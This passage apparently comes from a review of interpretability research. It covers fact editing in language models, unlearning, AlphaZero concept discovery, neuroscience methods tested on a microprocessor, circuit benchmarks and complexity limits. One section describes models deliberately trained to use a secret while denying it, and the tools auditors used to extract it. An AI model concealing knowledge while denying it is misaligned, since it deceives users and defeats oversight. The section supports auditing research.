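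| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with small weight changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine. But edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion takes a second edit.

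### Why tracing does not show where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits did not work better in the layers that tracing identified. The paper tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Tracing identified different layers for different facts, often outside the range that researchers usually edit. The success of ROME had seemed to confirm that the traced layers store the facts, but if they did, edits should have worked better there.

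Facts with stronger tracing effects were not easier to edit. In layer 6, the usual choice for this model, they were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Those percentages make the case against tracing look stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Near-perfect scores therefore cannot be the only reason tracing explained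 so little.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but provides little evidence about whether the fact was stored in that layer before the edit.

The best layer to edit seems to depend mainly on the model, and much less on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested three models on five sets of facts, comparing the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole set. On the false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled, editing the best single layer in GPT-2 XL scored 98.7%, and choosing the best layer for each fact scored 100%. On the hardest set, the scores were 82.6% and 89.0%, while the layer chosen by causal tracing scored 68.9%.

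The site that Meng and colleagues traced recurs in other models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a blank answer and fill in its words in any order. Tracing again pointed to feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the model, at the end of the subject's name, although the effect was weaker and more spread out. Editing there worked for answers consisting of a single token (a word or piece of a word) but often failed for longer ones. The researchers had optimised the edit only for a completely blank answer, but the model also had to continue from partly filled answers. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation fixed much of the problem.

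### Locating the lookup stage

A different way of locating facts has been more useful for editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried to find the stage where a model looks up a fact, rather than the later stage where it turns the fact into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained a decoder on each layer and chose the feed-forward layers where decoding accuracy rose fastest. They then trained only those layers so that the model would give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with edits to components chosen by other methods, including causal tracing. They used three models with seven to nine billion weights.

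Only the edits to the lookup stage carried over to a meaningful extent to multiple-choice questions about the athletes. After retraining on the correct sports of half of the athletes, models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts about the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage.

Decoders gave similar results. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then tested them on the edited athletes, so the decoders could not have memorised the answers. After edits based on causal tracing, the decoders could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the lookup stage, because the researchers had used decoders to choose it, but the multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have that problem.

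These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly tested whether the model would repeat the new answer to nearly the same prompt. Edits to many different layers can achieve that. Getting the model to use the new fact in other kinds of question is harder, and for that, where the edit is made seems to matter.

### Whether the old fact survives

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found more direct evidence that old facts survive editing. They used 3,000 edits to look for one set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would restore the original answers, whatever the fact. In three models, zeroing 10–15% of the matrix reversed 68–82% of ROME edits to facts not used in choosing the positions. The choice of positions is therefore unlikely to have supplied the answers, so the models probably still contained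 them.

According to Holmov and colleagues, an edit writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and later attention layers respond to it so strongly that the model no longer gives the original answer. When the researchers kept the chosen positions at zero during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits suppress facts without overwriting them. This is convincing for the model as a whole, but the experiment does not show that the edited layer still holds the old answer, which may come from other layers once the strong signal has gone.

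Suppression would also explain why edits often fail to spread to related facts. If someone edits a model to say that Lyon is the capital of France, its other knowledge about Paris does not change. Earlier tests of editing mainly used the edited prompt, paraphrases and unrelated prompts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes newer tests that check whether a change reaches the facts that follow from it. It also describes a newer test in which edits were less successful with natural questions, free-form answers and a series of edits.

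Researchers can also detect an edit from the weights alone. ROME adds a matrix of the form uvᵀ, the same form as a component in parameter decomposition, so it changes every row of W by a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer, and uses the edited matrix to identify the kind of fact that changed, such as a location. This is easier than recovering knowledge from ordinary training, because ROME inserts a fact in a single, regular change, while training builds up facts through a great many small ones.

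### Secrets with a known answer

No one has a full list of what a language model learned in ordinary training, so it is hard to check whether a method has recovered that knowledge correctly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got around this by training models to use a known piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appeared in its training data. Another followed encoded instructions without revealing them. A third answered questions as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing.

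The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets, and found that each used its secret about as well as the original model did with the secret in its prompt. The researchers then gave the output of various tools to a smaller language model, the auditor, and asked it to guess the secret.

One tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream from a middle layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the final state into word scores. If "gold" scores highly there, the model may represent the word without writing it. Another tool uses a sparse autoencoder, which turns activations into learned features, and ranks each feature by

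score = average activation × log(1/d),

where d is how frequently the feature is active in general. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 4 that is active half the time scores 2.8. A feature with an activation of 2 that is active 0.1% of the time scores 13.8. The formula therefore favours unusual features over those that are active on almost any text. Both tools come from research on artificial networks and read activations.

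The tools consistently helped the auditor, but the most effective method did not require access to the model's internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model often completed the sentence truthfully.

The test was easier than a real investigation because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, the user's gender had only two possible values, and the hints sometimes revealed the secret word. Training on a few hundred examples of one subject can also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this in the models with a secret word or gender by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

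### Features checked against biology

What models learn from scientific data can also be checked against existing labels, because scientists have already labelled much of that data. In 2025 Brixi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from all forms of life. One learned feature was active in prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. Others marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep in the finished RNA and the parts they cut out.

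The method analyses activations and comes from machine learning, not neuroscience. A match with known biology is good evidence of what a feature represents, especially if the feature is inactive elsewhere. But a match recovers something biologists already knew. If the prophage feature were active in a stretch of unlabelled DNA, biologists would have a prediction to test.

### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

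AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that decoders could predict many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The decoders relied on human labels, so they could find only concepts that people already had.

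Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and their method uses both:

1. Take two late versions of AlphaZero that differ slightly in strength, and find positions where they prefer different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
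2. For each position, record the network's activations along the line of play that the search chose (z⁺) and along an inferior line (z⁻).
3. Find a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, for which v·z⁺ is higher than v·z⁻ at every step. This list is the candidate concept.
4. Find other positions where the same v separates the good line from the inferior one. Use some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, and test it on the rest.
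5. Keep the concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games can reproduce v more accurately than activations from human games can.

For step 3, suppose the activations are (3, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 2) on the inferior one. Their dot products with v = (1, 0) are 3 and 1, so this v correctly scores the chosen line higher. With v = (0, 1) they are 1 and 2, so that v fails because it scores the inferior line higher.

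Step 4 removed 97.6% of the candidates, and step 5 removed 27.1% of the rest. In a control for step 4, the earlier versions of AlphaZero learned much less from randomly chosen positions than from positions that shared a concept, even though AlphaZero supplied the correct moves in both cases.

Schut and colleagues then taught some of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player solved about 12 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

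| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (the uncertainty in this average) of 0.12, which looks too small. Gains and losses come in whole puzzles, so these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

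It is also unclear what the players learned. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they may have just started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. The experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero could rule out general improvement because it included randomly chosen positions, but the experiment with grandmasters had no such comparison.

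The method draws little on neuroscience. It uses activations and search results, but not the weights. It comes closer than the other cases to recovering knowledge that was new to people, but it produces a set of examples rather than a statement of that knowledge. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later allowed White to sacrifice its queen. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as combining familiar tactics to improve the placement of pieces, but they say their descriptions may not capture it fully.

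## Tests of neuroscience methods on systems already understood

Schut and colleagues could not check whether they had fully recovered a chess concept, because nobody had a description of AlphaZero's knowledge to compare it with. Studies of brains have the same problem. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscience methods to a computer chip, which engineers understand completely. If the methods work, they should produce the description engineers already have.

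### Lesions, wiring and activity in a microprocessor

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. An earlier project had photographed it under a microscope and traced its wiring, so Jonas and Kording had a complete connectome of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that reproduced the state of each one. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so they observed only the first ten seconds after each one started.

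Engineers describe the chip at several levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in its registers (small internal stores). The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the methods would lead to this description.

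In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording lesioned each of the chip's transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on. They counted a lesion as disabling a game if the chip then failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) No transistor is specific to a game, because each is part of a simple general function such as addition. A neuroscientist might still conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, and one of each would form a double dissociation. Suppose that only Donkey Kong, while starting up, adds numbers large enough to carry a 1 into the highest digit. A fault in the transistor that handles this carry would stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games,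 although either might need the same carry later.

The chip's connectome was little more informative. An algorithm sorted the transistors around the registers into types by their connections. It found one group that holds values between clock ticks and another that controls the registers. These groups reflect real features of the design, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping does not explain what the circuits compute.

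Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, like the electrical pulse of a neuron. Some transistors had strong tuning curves, meaning that their spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects differences between the stages of a game.

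Other measurements also looked like recordings from brains. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, but the 64 together were far from independent, as is often true of neurons. Average activity had different rhythms in different regions of the chip. Researchers might take such rhythms in a brain as clues to how its regions communicate, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation.

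Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another region's activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. On the chip, it correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder.

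Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real but are little help in understanding how the chip processes information. They also chose the number of signals by hand, settling on six because it gave the most interpretable results.

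A lack of data cannot explain these failures, because the researchers had a perfect recording of every transistor.

### Differences between chips and trained networks

The chip is far more brittle than a brain or a trained network. Damaging any one of 44% of its transistors stops every game, whereas most networks can lose almost any single unit with little effect. Jonas and Kording acknowledge both this difference and the far greater functional specialisation of a large mammalian brain.

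A more basic difference is that the chip is a general-purpose machine, and everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the program it reads from memory. This is explicit storage in the sense that Lillian and colleagues used. Lesioning the chip's transistors therefore could not have located Donkey Kong. A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, so lesions can at least reach it. However, this difference does not defend the analyses of tuning curves, rhythms and Granger causality, which poorly described processing that the chip does carry out.

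The choice of behaviour also mattered, because starting a video game uses many operations together. Jonas and Kording grant that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. Circuit studies of language models come closer to this by comparing sentences that differ in only one respect.

### Lindsay's proposal to test the tools on artificial networks

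Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a better test of these methods than a chip because, like brains, they consist of many simple units working in parallel and learn their tasks. A network can test a method if it meets the method's assumptions, even if it doesn't work like a brain. Most artificial networks have no rhythms and respond identically each time they receive the same input, so they cannot test some methods, such as those that analyse rhythms or random variation.

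Lindsay also sees an advantage in the fact that nobody knows how a trained network works. A researcher who already knows that a chip contains adders may steer the analysis towards them and then credit the method with the discovery. In an unfamiliar network, the researcher has to test the method's result with a new experiment. Lindsay proposes four grades of success:

1. The result is empty or impossible to interpret.
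2. It gives some intuition but is too vague to act on.
3. It is clear enough to guide a new experiment.
4. The new experiment confirms it.

In her example, a network recognises handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. The method under test, demixed principal component analysis, tries to separate patterns of activity that depend on the digit from patterns that depend on the noise. If the patterns stay mixed, the method gets the lowest grade. If they separate, the researcher can delete those that depend on the noise. This should improve recognition, and the method gets the highest grade only if recognition does improve.

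Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit gets the highest grade by this standard because it correctly predicted mistakes in long lists. The six roles in the robot's network get the second-highest grade at best, because Lillian and colleagues tested no new prediction based on them.

Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every outcome, because publishing only successes would make any method look useful. Some tools have already done badly. Besides the work on selective units, Lindsay cites a 2019 study of networks with feedback loops, in which features unrelated to the networks' function affected the results of representational similarity analysis.

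Lindsay developed the proposal with computer scientist David Bau in a 2023 paper. The abstract, quoted in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, presents the tests mainly as a way to learn about the tools, but also about networks and brains. The Transmitter reports that at a workshop that year, Lindsay suggested merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field and said neuroscience would probably benefit most.

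### Benchmarks with known circuits

Researchers can also build networks whose circuits they know in advance. A tool called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out each step. These weights look unlike those of a trained model, so for InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, researchers trained new transformers to keep the same circuits with weights more like an ordinary model's.

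In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended this benchmark and tested methods on 16 held-out cases. Each method scores every connection by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. The researchers measured the probability that a random connection from the true circuit scores higher than a random connection outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

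A network trained on the known circuits of other models had a median of 0.946. A second method, which searches each model for connections that preserve its output and needs no known circuits, reached 0.950. Tan and colleagues describe both as competitive with five established methods, including attribution patching and a method that removes connections one at a time.

A method that ranks connections well enough to score 0.95 can still select many false ones, because circuits are small. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections, of which 20 form the circuit. A method with that score might select 18 of the 20, along with 10% of the other 980. That 10% is 98 connections, so only 18 of the 116 selected connections (16%) would belong to the circuit.

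Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods mainly on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. On four tasks, including name completion and arithmetic, they measured how much of the full model's behaviour each circuit preserved at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. They scored a circuit's performance separately from how closely it matches the model, so a circuit that restores 120% of the model's score gains on the first measure but loses on the second. The second measure addresses the problem that Bushnaq and colleagues found in circuits that outperform the full model.

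Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep found the best circuits. Mueller and colleagues separately tested methods for locating where a model represents a particular variable, and the best one used supervised training to search for it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the model's activations, which agrees with Arora and colleagues' doubts about learned features. Later entrants improved the circuits by combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

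These benchmarks are evidence of progress, mainly in finding which connections matter. A correct list of connections does not by itself explain what a circuit does, just as a map of the wires in an adder does not explain that it adds.

The results may also fail to carry over to ordinary models, a concern cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). That paper reports that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026) points out that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of the methods. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

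### The argument for studying training instead of weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that trained weights are the right thing to study, an objection that better benchmarks would not answer. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights that nobody can summarise. They conclude that we understand such a network best through its design, learning rule, training objective and the source of its data.

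Their argument depends on how far knowledge can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following just three rules. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays it well has to reflect the game's complexity. Much knowledge of the world is also hard to compress. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and no general principle implies these facts. A short description of a network that encodes thousands of such facts would have to leave most of them out.

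Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain as physicists describe a gas, using a few quantities such as temperature and pressure instead of tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. They suggest that neuroscientists should study how the brain learns before trying to explain how it works.

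The argument is persuasive about organisation, which two groups explained without reading individual weights. Dobs and colleagues attributed the separation of faces and objects to the tasks they trained their network on, and Margalit and colleagues obtained brain-like maps by adding a term to the training objective.

But a learning rule cannot reveal what a particular network has learned. Depending on the data, the same code can produce a network that has learned a secret word or one that has not, and nobody can read all the data used to train a large language model. Researchers can also recover one fact or one circuit without having a short description of everything else in the network. They used the bracket circuit to predict a specific mistake that the training code alone would not have revealed. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that researchers may one day understand a trained image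 classifier, and that rough summaries can already be useful for simple functions such as eye movements.

### The computational difficulty of finding small circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, respond directly to the optimism of Lindsay and Bau. They argue that complete access to a network does not make it easy to answer questions about it. One of their problems is this:

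*Given a network M, an input x and a whole number u, is there a set of at most u units that gives the same output on x as M when all other units are removed?*

They proved that this problem is NP-hard for networks of fully connected layers whose units turn negative sums into zero. NP is a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. A method that solved an NP-hard problem efficiently in every case could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, where "efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result therefore rules out such a method for this problem only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

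One version of the proof starts from a known hard problem. In a group of people, are there k who all know one another? Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know one another, and two more. They choose the weights so that a circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

units is sufficient exactly when k such people exist. For k = 3, the circuit has three pair units, three person units and the two extra ones, or eight in total. An efficient method for finding small circuits would therefore also find groups of acquaintances efficiently.

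The problem stays hard even if the circuit and several other features of the network are small, although this result depends on a second unproved assumption (FPT ≠ W[1]). Efficient methods also cannot guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. The 2024 theorems leave open whether an efficient method could guarantee a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

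In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extended the analysis to many other questions. The table lists four of them. "Efficient" means they found an efficient method.

| Task | One given input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u units | NP-complete | Probably harder still |
| Find at most u units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
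| Find a sufficient circuit and one unit that it cannot lose | Efficient | Open |
| Find units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Efficient | Open |

The last row describes a localiser, so selective units are among the easiest to find.

The third row suggests why practical methods can still be useful. If units are removed one at a time until none is left, the output for a given input must change from right to wrong at some point, because the full network gets it right and, unless the task is trivial, the empty one does not. The circuit just before that change is sufficient, but removing the next unit makes it fail. Repeatedly halving the range in which the change occurs would find such a point among a million units in about 20 tests. The circuit may contain many unnecessary units, but it works on that input. Adolfi and colleagues think that methods which remove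 one component at a time succeed largely because they solve this easier problem.

Hardness proofs also concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to analyse than one built to encode a puzzle about acquaintances. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because different methods often find different circuits. For a single input, researchers can check a proposed circuit by running it once, and they could translate the search for one into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. Checking a circuit on every possible input is much harder, which may explain why circuits that pass the original tests often fail on new examples.

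*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already reported similar limits for abstract models of biological circuits, so the problem also arises for brains.

### Several explanations for the same network

Even a complete search may produce more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, an average of about 536 each.

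One reason is that a single unit can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who treats anything above 0.5 as "true" will conclude that the unit computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes AND. The interpretations of all the units in the circuit have to be consistent with each other, which rules out some combinations but leaves many.

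Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They looked for units that could represent the intermediate steps, then swapped activations to test whether the network responded as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements of their steps altogether. The problem therefore affects interventions as well as observations.

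When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced this number, presumably because the units had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Adding an irrelevant unit to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit, but not a meaningfully different explanation. XOR also has only four basic input combinations, so the tests can do little to distinguish between explanations. A language model has to behave correctly on far more varied inputs. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that one behaviour of a language model can also yield several distinct circuits, depending on how the researcher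 does the analysis.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody needs to choose between them. An engineer who only wants to predict or change a network's behaviour might not need to choose between explanations either. Claims about where knowledge is stored do require a choice, because two explanations that place the same step in different units cannot both be right about its location. Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle that choice in these experiments. A better test would be to find an input or an ablation for which the explanations predict different outputs, and then try it on the network.
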